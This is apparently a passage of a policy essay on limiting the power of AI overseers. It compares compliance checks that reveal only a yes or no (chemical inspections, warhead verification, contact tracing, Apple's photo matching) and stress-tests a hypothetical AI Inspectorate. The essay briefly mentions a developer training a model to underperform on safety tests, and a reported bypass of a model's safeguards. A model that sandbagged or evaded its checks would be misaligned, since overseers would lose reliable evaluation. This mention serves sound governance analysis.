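This kind of check suits rules that a program can verify from records. The program can count the chips in a cluster, compare a run's compute with a threshold, or confirm that a piece of software's hash appears on an approved list. Rules about training data are harder to check this way. A program can confirm that a particular banned file is absent, but a developer could evade a simple list of hashes by changing one character in the file, which gives it a new hash.

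No such program can decide whether a model is dangerous. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a sealed processor could run a safety test and reveal only whether the model passed. But they say that making tests reliable is a very difficult open problem when a developer may have trained its model to underperform on them. Baker and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a technical rule, such as a compute cap, without satisfying the policy behind it. Evaluators need to try different questions, follow up on odd answers and argue about what the answers mean. A one-bit check could spare an overseer from holding a register of exact compute figures, but it can't replace people with access to the model.

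Such a check also works only on computers that the overseer knows about. Signed logs from a declared data centre contain no trace of a second one elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, finding hidden computers is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of these chips would reach the cap of 10^26 operations in less than ten months.

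The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to identify the sites of about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory is more promising, because so few firms can make them. For older chips, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, building permits, whistleblowers and intelligence. An overseer using any of these methods learns who owns chips and often where they are, so there still need to be limits on how that information is used, stored and shared.

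## How limited-disclosure checks have fared in practice

No AI overseer yet relies on a device that shows only whether a developer kept a rule. Chemical weapons inspectors have used a similar check for years, and weapons laboratories, health agencies and Apple have built or designed others. The engineers behind these checks found good ways to keep secrets from the people doing the checking, but had much more trouble controlling what a check looks for and who can change it.

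### Chemical weapons inspections

OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants to check that nobody is using them to make weapons. A plant's owner may fear that an inspector who takes a sample will also learn a valuable recipe. The inspectors' main instrument separates a mixture into its ingredients, breaks each one into fragments and records the fragments' masses. Software then compares the results with libraries of known chemicals, and with a large enough library it could identify most of what the plant makes.

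Some companies insist that inspectors run their chemical analyser in a "restricted" mode, according to *Sampling and Analysis*, a description by the OPCW's laboratory from about 2014. In this mode, inspectors use only the OPCW's own library of about 5,000 chemicals instead of the big general-purpose libraries. The analyser reports any chemical it finds on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists without revealing the plant's other ingredients. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) similarly lets inspectors analyse samples only to confirm that a plant has no undeclared chemicals from those lists, unless the parties agree on more.

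The analyser can recognise only what is in its library, so the OPCW controls additions closely. Its *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024) sets out the steps for adding entries.

1. A laboratory submits its measurements of a chemical.
2. At least three specialists in the technique review the data and must agree.
3. A validation group proposes the entry to the OPCW's director-general. Governments nominate the group's members, as OPCW (2025) explains.
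4. The director-general asks the Executive Council, made up of member states, to approve it.

Any OPCW member can ask for the data and object before the Council meets. OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-scheduled Chemicals* (2025) records that nobody objected to the batch the Council approved in July 2025. That batch covered chemicals outside the treaty's lists, such as substances that form when a nerve agent breaks down. Inspectors may use such approved entries only if the inspected country agrees. An OPCW text from 2017, apparently a draft, had required only that the two sides negotiate.

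A country can therefore stop inspectors from widening a search on its territory, which protects strongly against mission creep but also helps a country that is cheating. The library also grows slowly. In *Verification* (2015), the OPCW's scientific advisers blamed slow progress in chemical analysis on members' reluctance to accept and pay for new procedures, instruments and reference data. Some of the delay is technical. According to OPCW (2026), the validation group rejected most of about 100 postponed data sets at a recent meeting because they fell short of its standards. The group also decided not to pursue data on around 50 chemicals related to the tear gas CS.

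The nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisonings shows the danger of relying on a fixed list. Soviet chemists had developed that family of agents decades earlier, but the agent was not yet on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists (Government of Canada, 2021). An analyser that reported only listed chemicals would have missed it. Member states added these agents to the lists in 2019, after one state had objected to an earlier proposal.

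The OPCW could identify the Salisbury agent because its analysts can look for any substance when someone may have used a chemical weapon. The restricted mode is for routine visits, and it has faced few hard tests. Around 2014 the OPCW took samples on only eight to ten missions a year, and no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, which is open to any member that suspects another of cheating.

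### Nuclear warheads

Disarmament inspectors need to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a real warhead. But its owner will not let them see the design, and cannot legally reveal it to a country without nuclear weapons.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative and designed an information barrier. Detectors measured the radiation from a closed container, and a shielded computer checked whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The inspector saw only red or green lights. Engineers kept working after the initiative ended and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the governments never signed the agreement that would have put it to use.

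No treaty has relied on such a device to verify a warhead. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and under New START, which expired in February 2026, used neutron detectors for simpler jobs, such as confirming that an object was not nuclear.

#### Satisfying both sides

Politics explains part of this, but the device also has to satisfy both the warhead's owner, who worries about a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector, who worries about a hidden switch that turns the light green. According to a UK government paper on its verification research, both parties must approve any equipment as unable to collect sensitive information and restricted to its agreed tasks.

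That approval is hard to keep valid. Whoever last had the device alone could have altered it. Once it has measured a real warhead, it may contain secrets, so the warhead's owner will not let the inspector take it home and open it, and the inspector has to trust a machine that the other side keeps.

Britain and Norway tried to build trust by designing the hardware and software together. Slides published by JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency, describe their exercises. In 2009 Norway played "Torland", a country with nuclear weapons, and British inspectors playing "Luvania" watched it dismantle a mock weapon. The two countries swapped roles the next year. NPT Review Conference's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) lists three areas of later research: information barriers, ways to let inspectors into secret sites, and ways to build confidence in the process. Experts who discussed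 the project at the EastWest Institute, a think tank, still called authenticating warheads "a significant challenge".

Simpler parts may make inspection equipment easier to trust. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, few enough to examine, and its makers almost certainly did not plan a back door for warhead inspections. AI chips have tens of billions of transistors, too many to check this way.

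#### Loading the detectors in advance

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their method never records the secret, so it doesn't need a computer to hide it.

The inspector fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors. Suppose a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through to detector A and 700 to detector B. The owner secretly loads A with 700 counts and B with 300 beforehand. After the test both detectors read about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to A, that detector reads about 1,150 and the inspector sees that something is wrong. (The owner also varies the starting counts at random, so that the noise in the totals gives nothing away.)

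An owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set goes behind the inspected object and which goes behind a warhead that both sides accept as real. If one set suits the fake and the other suits the real warhead, the inspector has an even chance of exposing the cheating in each round. After ten rounds, the owner would escape detection about once in a thousand attempts.

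The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so they need no electronics. In 2016 Glaser, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes and could tell different patterns apart. But someone still has to supply the first genuine warhead, perhaps by letting inspectors pick one from a deployed missile. A failed test also leaks information, because the uneven counts show where the two objects differ, so an honest owner who misaligned a warhead could reveal part of its design.

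### Contact tracing

In April 2020, health agencies wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19, but a central record of who had met whom would also interest the police. Apple and Google designed a system that kept records of these encounters on the phones.

1. Each phone broadcasts a random-looking code over Bluetooth and changes it every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Nearby phones store the codes they receive for about two weeks.
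3. A person who tests positive can choose to upload the keys that produced their own codes.
4. Every phone downloads these keys, works out the codes and looks for them in its own memory.
5. If a phone finds a long enough close encounter, it warns its owner.

Guests used Luca, a private German app, to register when they entered a restaurant or bar, so that the health office could find them after an outbreak.

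| | Apple–Google design | Luca |
|---|---|---|
| Held centrally | Keys from infected people who chose to share them | Encrypted names, addresses, phone numbers and lengths of stay |
| Available to police from the central system | Random numbers, with no names, places or contacts | A venue's guest list, if the health office cooperated |
| Available to the health office | No list of contacts | People to call |

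In November 2021 a man died after a fall as he left a restaurant in Mainz. Police and prosecutors looking for witnesses asked the local health office for data from Luca, a Covid tracing app, and obtained details of 21 people, according to The Local's *German police under fire for using Covid tracing app to find witnesses* (2022). German law allowed only health authorities to use the data. The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022) reports that the prosecutors later admitted they had no legal basis for the request.

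In Singapore, the law had always let police demand TraceTogether data, but police in Mainz obtained data from the Luca app even though the law forbade it. Luca's encryption did not prevent this, because the health office could lawfully unlock the data for tracing and did so for another purpose. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) quotes politicians warning that the case would help groups opposed to all pandemic rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Vulnerability in contact tracing app Luca* describes a technical flaw in the central system that would have let an attacker hide malicious code in the data Luca sent to health offices and paralyse their computers.

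9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) contrasts this with the Apple–Google design, which does not record where people have been and sends governments nothing without the user's permission. Under that design, the police request in Mainz would have produced no witnesses. Police could still have seized one person's phone, but the codes stored on it would not have named the people nearby.

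#### What health agencies gave up

Health agencies could not phone the people the app had warned, check whether they stayed at home, or map where infections happened. They also found it harder to tell whether the app worked, which is one reason some governments at first preferred central systems.

The app still seems to have done a lot of good. Chris Wymant and colleagues (2021) estimated that the version used in England and Wales prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in the last three months of 2020, depending on the method. They could study the app because phones sent back anonymous totals. Human contact tracers could learn more about each case, so the best comparison is probably between the app alone and the app combined with human tracers.

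Apple and Google controlled the rules, as a later dispute showed. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the same app that would have asked infected users to upload a list of venues they had visited. Their decision protected users' privacy, but it also meant that two companies had overruled an elected government on public health. The cryptography would not have prevented them from allowing the update.

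### Apple's plan to match photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies searched for such images on their own servers, but Apple wanted to do part of the matching on the phone so that it would learn nothing about a user's other pictures. Apple (2021) explained the process in a security review of the plan.

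1. Child safety organisations make fingerprints of known abuse images, and Apple puts an encrypted list of them on every phone.
2. The phone makes a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it. This fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, is meant to stay the same if someone resizes or crops the picture.
3. The phone compares the fingerprint with the list in encrypted form and attaches the result to the photo. The phone cannot read the result.
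4. Apple's servers can open the results only after an account passes a threshold, initially about 30 matches, and then only for the photos that match.
5. An Apple employee looks at small copies of those photos. If they show abuse, the employee disables the account and reports it.

The threshold of 30 matches protects people from errors. Apple found three false matches in a test of 100 million harmless photos, but cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos could expect one false match. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting 30 would be about 10^-33.

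False matches would not be independent if someone caused them on purpose. People extracted the fingerprinting software from existing iPhones and published it, and within 48 hours others had made images that matched a chosen fingerprint. Apple had planned for such attacks with a second, secret fingerprint on its servers, as well as the human check.

#### Who controls the list

Critics immediately pointed out that the software would look for any image on the list, so a government could order Apple to add pictures of a banned protest. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that Apple had first planned to use one American organisation's list. Within days of the criticism, Apple promised to include an image only if child safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted it independently. It also promised to give all users the same list,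 publish the list's hash so that people could detect a change, and refuse any request to add other material.

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, published in October 2021, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues replied that Apple's rule made abuse harder but did not prevent it. The fourteen security experts, including Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, argued that governments can collude, and asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. Apple could also drop the rule under pressure. It had given way before, when it moved Chinese users' data to centres run by a state-owned company.

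An attacker might not need to corrupt the organisations. Abelson and colleagues describe how someone could alter a real abuse image until it had the same fingerprint as, say, a photo of a political rival. Two honest organisations might both add the altered image, and the list would then also match the rival's photo.

Apple reasonably replied that its reviewers would see that the photo did not show abuse and would not report it. The attack would work only if Apple told them to look for something else. But the reviewers, the software and the promise to refuse all depended on Apple, so a government that could coerce the company might defeat all three at once.

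Outside checks were difficult because the images were secret. An auditor could confirm that every fingerprint came from two organisations, but nobody could publish the pictures to show what the fingerprints represented. A government had already misused a similar scanner. Abelson and colleagues cite Green Dam, software that China required on new computers in 2009. The authorities advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement.

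Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022) reports that the company chose instead to expand a tool that warns children about sexual images in messages. In an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, Apple (2023) made the same argument its critics had made, asking how users could know that a tool for one type of surveillance had not been "reconfigured to surveil for other content such as political activity".

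Dropping the plan meant giving up its potential benefits. Sarah Gardner, who ran the campaign, had written to Apple that the plan could have removed millions of abuse images while respecting privacy. Because Apple never launched it, nobody knows how well the company's promises would have held, and the case against the plan rests on argument and on precedents like Green Dam. Still, Apple had the most to gain from defending the design, and it concluded that it could not make the design safe.

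### From a compute cap to a banned topic

An overseer can use a check of this kind to look for anything, even though the check limits what the overseer learns. Apple's encryption would have protected holiday photos just as well if the list of images to detect had contained protest photos. AI compliance checks have the same gap, because the protected computer that runs a test of a compute cap could also run a test for a forbidden customer or subject.

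| Rule | Records the program must read | Answer the overseer receives |
|---|---|---|
| The training run used less than 10^26 operations | Operation counts | Yes or no |
| The company did no work for a named customer | Account records | Yes or no |
| The model never discussed a banned topic | Users' conversations | Yes or no |

Each of the three rules reveals one bit, and a zero-knowledge proof could work for any of them. The second rule would still let a government find a journalist's AI provider by asking each company in turn. If the check also controls the chips, the government could use it to block the journalist's work without receiving any information.

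The middle column gives the best protection. A program that receives only operation counts cannot search conversations, whatever rule someone loads into it. The warhead devices had this advantage, because a machine that only measures radiation has few other uses. But the most thorough AI checks need much richer records. Cankaya and colleagues' fingerprinting scheme, for example, requires the developer to store users' text and a secured computer to read samples of it, so a new program could search the same text for a topic. Governments should accept less certainty about compute if the alternative is to build an archive of conversations and a machine for searching it.

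A compute cap has the advantage over Apple's list that it doesn't need to be secret. A developer can read the whole program, compare its hash with the published one and refuse to run anything else. A confidential list of banned customers would remove this advantage, because its hash could prove that every company had received the same list, but not who was on it. An AI law could therefore forbid secret lists and require each rule to have the same wording for every developer. It could also require several parties to approve a new rule, as the chip proposals do, though this wouldn't prevent an abuse that all the parties wanted.

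Rules that are hard to change also go out of date. A compute cap may miss a dangerous model once developers learn to train one with fewer operations, much as the restricted analyser would have missed the Salisbury agent. AI inspectors could manage this by using two kinds of check, as the OPCW uses two kinds of analysis. Routine checks could read only operation counts to test compliance with the cap. If there was evidence that a particular developer had broken the law, a judge could let inspectors examine that developer's other records for that case only.

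## How the safeguards work together under pressure

Someone who wants to misuse an oversight body will target its weakest safeguard. Designers can look for that safeguard by writing a full set of rules for one institution and then trying to get around them.

Suppose a country creates an AI Inspectorate. Developers must declare every training run above 10^25 operations, submit their most capable models for testing 30 days before release, and hold a licence that the Inspectorate can suspend. Its founders distrust both future ministers and the Inspectorate's own staff, so they write the following rules into the law.

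| Safeguard | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Officials may use the files only to prevent mass casualties, major cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, and no other law gives access to them |
| Board | Five members serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year; the government, the opposition, the supreme court, the national auditor and the academy of sciences choose one each |
| Votes | Four members must agree to share a file, three to suspend a licence for 90 days, and two to order a 14-day pause |
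| Suspensions | The board publishes a finding that rests on tests, and must prove its case if the developer asks for a hearing |
| Publication | Two outside bodies log every request and every opened file; any board member can read everything and warn parliament |
| Stored data | The Inspectorate keeps rounded compute figures for two years and transcripts of passed tests for 90 days; failed tests stay encrypted until three members combine their keys |
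| Chips | The Inspectorate has no technical means of switching off a chip |

The rules on suspension borrow from the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and Congress would receive a copy of every order.

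### A trade ministry asks for the declarations

The trade ministry is planning subsidies and wants to know which developers are furthest ahead, so it writes to the Inspectorate for two years of declarations. The outside logs record the letter on arrival. The board has to refuse, because even with four votes it cannot authorise a use the law prohibits. The ministry can ask parliament to change the law, but that would take months and alert every developer. It could also use its own powers to demand the figures from the developers, who could challenge the demand in court.

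An inspector who hopes for a job at the ministry could pass on the list more quickly by phone, reading out the whole thing in five minutes. The log would show only that the inspector had opened some files for a plausible reason, though an auditor might later wonder why one person had opened 20 developers' files in an afternoon. Because the figures are rounded, the ministry would learn roughly who trains the largest models but little about how they do it.

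All of this assumes that the ministry and the Inspectorate are separate. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Inspectorate's job to a new under secretary inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry and runs export controls. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary. The bill's text calls for rules to protect trade secrets in outside evaluators' reports, but the sponsors' summary lists no limit on how the rest of the department may use what the under secretary receives. A trade ministry with the overseer inside it would have little need to request the information.

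### A new government wants to punish one developer

A new government wants to suspend the licence of a developer whose chief executive backed its opponents in the election. It chooses only one of the five board members, and may have to wait years for that seat to fall vacant. It would then need two more votes and a published finding that could survive a hearing. If it dismissed the other four members by email, the board would have too few members to cast the three votes that a suspension needs. Replacing the board by law would take months, even with a loyal parliament.

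The government would probably leave the Inspectorate alone and use a different law, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Commerce Department used an even faster method in June 2026. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that on 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

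The letter was an "is informed" notice, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had often used such notices to stop sales of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in its breadth. An executive order signed ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of frontier models, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed pre-clearance anyway.

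Nobody has shown that the order was a punishment. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly planned no such controls on models with similar abilities, and Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The letter set no standard for testing either account.

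Customers noticed at once that the models were gone, but they learned the legal grounds only when Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few named countries, yet applied to foreigners of every nationality. The department's earlier guidance also suggested that letting someone use software remotely does not "release" the technology behind it. A lawsuit followed on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW.

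The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its own procedure the only way a federal official can restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could give a different reason, such as export control or supplier reliability. The Inspectorate's founders could close that gap if they defined the protected subject by an order's effect, so that any order stopping a developer from offering a model because of what the model can do must go through the board.

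### An emergency decree orders chips disabled

After an AI agent's cyberattack shuts down several hospitals, the government decrees that the Inspectorate must disable the chips in every large data centre. The Inspectorate has no switch that can do this, so the government has to order the operators to shut down, and send police or cut off the power if they refuse. The shutdown could be done within hours if the operators cooperate but might take days if they resist, and the whole country would know about it in either case.

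If the chips needed regular permission from a single signer, one official could stop them by withholding it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports Vipra's (2024) argument that effective hardware controls would let governments shut down any computing they found inconvenient, and that the history of surveillance technology makes this likely. Hardware that only reports on its own use is safer because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, its owner would always know what it was verifying and could refuse an illegal demand.

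A running attack can do a lot of damage in a few hours, so two members of the Inspectorate's board can order a developer to pause a model for 14 days. In July 2026, members of the US House proposed a stronger power in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for identifying AI agents in China, gives a useful checklist for any such switch: who orders its use, by what process, with what appeal and what public reporting.

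The checklist leaves out how the emergency ends. Since 1985 Congress has been able to end a national emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. The Inspectorate's country would do better to let an emergency decree lapse after 14 days unless parliament votes to keep it.

### A court or a thief seeks the files

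A newspaper suing a developer asks a court for the Inspectorate's test transcripts. The law bars the court from seizing them, just as Germany's toll law bars the seizure of lorry records, and the Inspectorate has already deleted most of them. The developer learns of the request and has weeks to oppose it. A judge might still read the ban narrowly, particularly if the newspaper argues that the transcripts contain evidence of a crime.

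A thief can take data without persuading anyone to release it. In 2014 hackers entered the US Office of Personnel Management and copied background investigations covering 21.5 million people. The office discovered the theft the following spring. Because it had kept investigation records from as far back as 2000, the hackers got about 15 years of private information in one operation.

A thief who broke into the Inspectorate would find 90 days of transcripts and two years of rounded figures, but could not read the encrypted archive of failed tests without three members' keys. Inspectors need to read recent transcripts to do their work, so anyone who took over an inspector's computer could read them too. Those transcripts could include working attack code for an unreleased model.

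| Attempt | Safeguard that acts | What someone must break or change | Time needed | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry writes for the declarations | Purpose rule and request log | The law | Months | Parliament and developers |
| Ministry phones a friendly inspector | Rounded figures | The inspector's duty of secrecy | Minutes | Perhaps an auditor, much later |
| Government presses the board to suspend a licence | Split appointments and published findings | Two more members' votes, or the law | Months or years | Everyone |
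| Government uses another law | A clause making the board's procedure the only one | The clause, or the stated reason for the order | Hours | Customers, though the reasons may stay secret |
| Decree orders chips disabled | The lack of a switch | The operators' refusal | Hours or days | Everyone |
| Court orders disclosure | Ban on seizure, then deletion | The law, or its interpretation | Weeks | The developer |
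| Thief copies the files | Deletion and split keys | The computers' security | Hours | Possibly nobody for months |

The board and the logs work well against formal requests, but they do little against theft or an informal request by phone. In those cases, the damage depends mainly on how much data the Inspectorate has kept.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Deletion can destroy evidence that the board needs. Suppose a board member suspects in December that inspectors were lenient with a favoured developer in the spring. The transcripts of passed tests would show this, but they have been deleted. The Inspectorate could keep a random 5% of these transcripts in the encrypted archive for two years. If inspectors had wrongly passed 40 of 400 tests, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one of the 40. A thief who defeated the encryption would get 20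 old transcripts instead of 400.

Secrecy can weaken a legal duty to publish. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact their public reports for national security, among other reasons. Its regulations would have to go through the usual American process of public notice and comment, but that process exempts military and foreign affairs functions. Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, observes that the United States now has far more security agencies than when Congress wrote these exemptions. An official might avoid the public comment that the bill seems to promise by describing an AI rule as a matter of foreign affairs. The Inspectorate's law should have a judge decide whether an exemption applies.

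Quorums slow down urgent decisions. If each of the five members has a 0.7 probability of answering the phone within an hour, the chance of reaching at least three is about 0.84. The chance of reaching at least two is about 0.97, so the 14-day pause needs only two votes. But two captured members could then harass a developer indefinitely by ordering one pause after another, so a second pause on the same grounds should need three votes.

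A board that ministers cannot control may also widen its own mission. The Inspectorate could decide that "loss of control over a model" includes a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, and no minister could overrule it. The FRONTIER Act has an unusual protection against this. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but could not lower it. Raising it reduces the number of developers covered. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. But if a dangerous model fell below the threshold, only Congress could bring it back under the law.

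### What to build first

A new body with little money should start with the safeguards it cannot add later. Limits on data collection are one example, because the body can collect more data at any time but cannot make people forget what they have already seen.

1. Collect rounded figures only, and leave detailed records with the companies. This costs nothing.
2. Put the purpose rule, the ban on access under other laws and the expiry of suspensions into the founding law. A later parliament may not want to add them.
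3. Have an outside body keep the request log. Free software for this already exists, because website certificates depend on it.
4. Require two people with different appointers to approve every disclosure, even if a full board has to wait.
5. Leave zero-knowledge proofs and secured rooms until other people have made them work.

The oversight body can then spend almost all its money on testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains why testing capacity matters, using a proposal to require the US testing centre to examine models before release. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. A shortage of testers also threatens an oversight body's independence, because a body without its own experts will borrow them from an intelligence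 agency, as UNSCOM did.

### Madison's parchment barriers

A determined enough government can repeal the law, pack the board and seize the computers, so these safeguards may seem naive. James Madison made the general argument in *Federalist* No. 48 in February 1788, when he questioned whether "parchment barriers", the written limits a constitution sets on each branch, were enough. He cited American states whose legislatures had repeatedly taken powers that their constitutions gave to other branches. That October he told Thomas Jefferson that Virginia had violated its bill of rights whenever it conflicted with popular feeling.

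Jefferson replied in March 1789 that a bill of rights would give judges something to enforce. He admitted that it would not always work, but said that one extra brace often holds up a building that would have fallen without it. Madison changed his mind enough to propose the American Bill of Rights three months later, arguing partly that independent courts would defend it.

Later research partly supports both men. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016) studied six political rights across many countries. Constitutional rights that people exercise alone, such as free speech, made little measurable difference to how governments behaved. Rights to form unions and political parties had more effect, apparently because they create organisations with the means to defend them. American gun owners have protected the deletion of background-check records in the same way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes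 giving civil society groups formal seats in the oversight of AI hardware, access to its audit logs and the right to challenge decisions before an independent body. This might create similar defenders for people who have no lobby.

Delay can also matter a great deal. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly asks. Soldiers entered the Assembly, but staff barricaded the doors, and at about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court later credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

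People saved South Korea's constitution, but they relied on its text. Assembly members knew from it what to vote on, and soldiers knew which side was acting lawfully. The soldiers' reluctance gave the members time to vote. Forethought warns that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey one leader. An off-switch in every chip would do the same on a smaller scale, since whoever controlled it could shut down a data centre without needing people to force their way in.

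Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could strip away many safeguards, but still expects the safeguards to lower the risk substantially, partly because leaders may not think of seizing power until they see an easy opportunity. This explanation fits the cases from tax, census and policing better than Madison's argument does. Most of those officials wanted something useful that was within reach, rather than tyranny, and they often took it within days.

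Madison's objection is strongest against a written purpose rule with no other safeguard. Congress set aside one such rule within months of the United States entering the Second World War. The objection is much weaker where officials never collected the data or have already deleted it.

### Five guardrails for compute

One attempt to set limits on AI oversight before governments had built the systems to carry it out is old enough to judge. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments could steer AI through its chips, which are easier to find, count and withhold than data or software. The 19 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, also warned that this would centralise power, that kill switches could be hacked or manipulated, that stores of information about compute would attract bad actors, and that companies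 might capture the controls for their own ends. They therefore proposed five guardrails.

| Guardrail | What became of it by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone | Widely followed: the EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and the FRONTIER Act's is 10^26 |
| Use methods that protect privacy, such as a check that reveals one bit | Still research; no AI overseer relies on one |
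| Restrict compute in advance only where punishment afterwards would be too late | No binding American standard; the June letter to Anthropic gave no detailed reasons |
| Review thresholds and lists at least once a year | The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds every two years |
| Add legal safeguards, such as limits on what regulators may request, public consultation, inspectors general and court review | Many appear in the FRONTIER Act; the June letter bypassed public consultation |

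The guardrail that governments have followed most closely is also the easiest to follow. In 2022 data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so regulators gave up almost nothing by leaving the rest alone. The other guardrails would require a government to give up information or discretion. American policy also changed direction in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which Sastry and colleagues had cited as a model of narrow scope. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and the bill will die if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

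The June letter did not strictly break the guardrails, because it was not a compute control. But it shows their limit, since a government that cannot easily restrict chips may restrict the model instead. In April 2026, Ansari was still warning that central control of compute could help leading firms capture regulation and suppress academic and open-source research.

### Leicht's case for dividing power

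Madison thought written limits on power were weak, so he proposed dividing it among officials with reasons to resist one another. Leicht's 2026 essay *Locked Down* applies much the same idea to AI. Leicht expects the American government to bring frontier AI under national security control whatever anyone argues, because the dangers are real and no official wants to be blamed for ignoring them. Leicht also expects each incident to add a restriction, part of which will remain after the alarm has passed.

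Voluntary testing can become a way to delay releases without any new legal power. Under the June executive order, companies voluntarily show the government their models before release. Leicht predicts that once the National Security Agency sees a model first, officials will realise they can delay it by taking longer over the tests, and that developers will go along because they fear something worse. Classification then strengthens the agencies' position, since they can say that only they have the knowledge to decide, and nobody outside can check.

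Leicht would divide this power in three places. Within the executive, civilian agencies should keep a role in testing so that AI is not left solely to intelligence services. Congress should pass a modest law soon, and Leicht thinks the FRONTIER Act is the best available. Waiting for a better bill risks legislating in a crisis, and laws passed then, such as the PATRIOT Act, tend to give the executive more power. Outside government, independent evaluators should become so good at testing that officials have no excuse for moving the work into a secret agency. Leicht also wants protection for whistleblowers and an accident investigator that can demand evidence but cannot regulate, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

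The evaluators are the least secure part of this plan. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an evaluator, but the under secretary would license evaluators and could revoke a licence, for instance if technology had made an evaluator's methods obsolete. This power is sensible for dealing with incompetent evaluators, but it would also let the under secretary, an appointee of the Commerce Secretary, threaten the business of an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the government. The bill would let an expert panel advise on such decisions, but requiring the panel's consent would protect evaluators better.

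Leicht concedes that none of this would stop a government determined to take full control. The case instead assumes that many officials would rather have someone competent decide which models are safe than decide themselves. The White House's decision to have companies hire outside auditors is consistent with that. The halt to the testing centre's public reports a few months earlier suggests that officials may want help with the work while keeping control of what the public learns from it.
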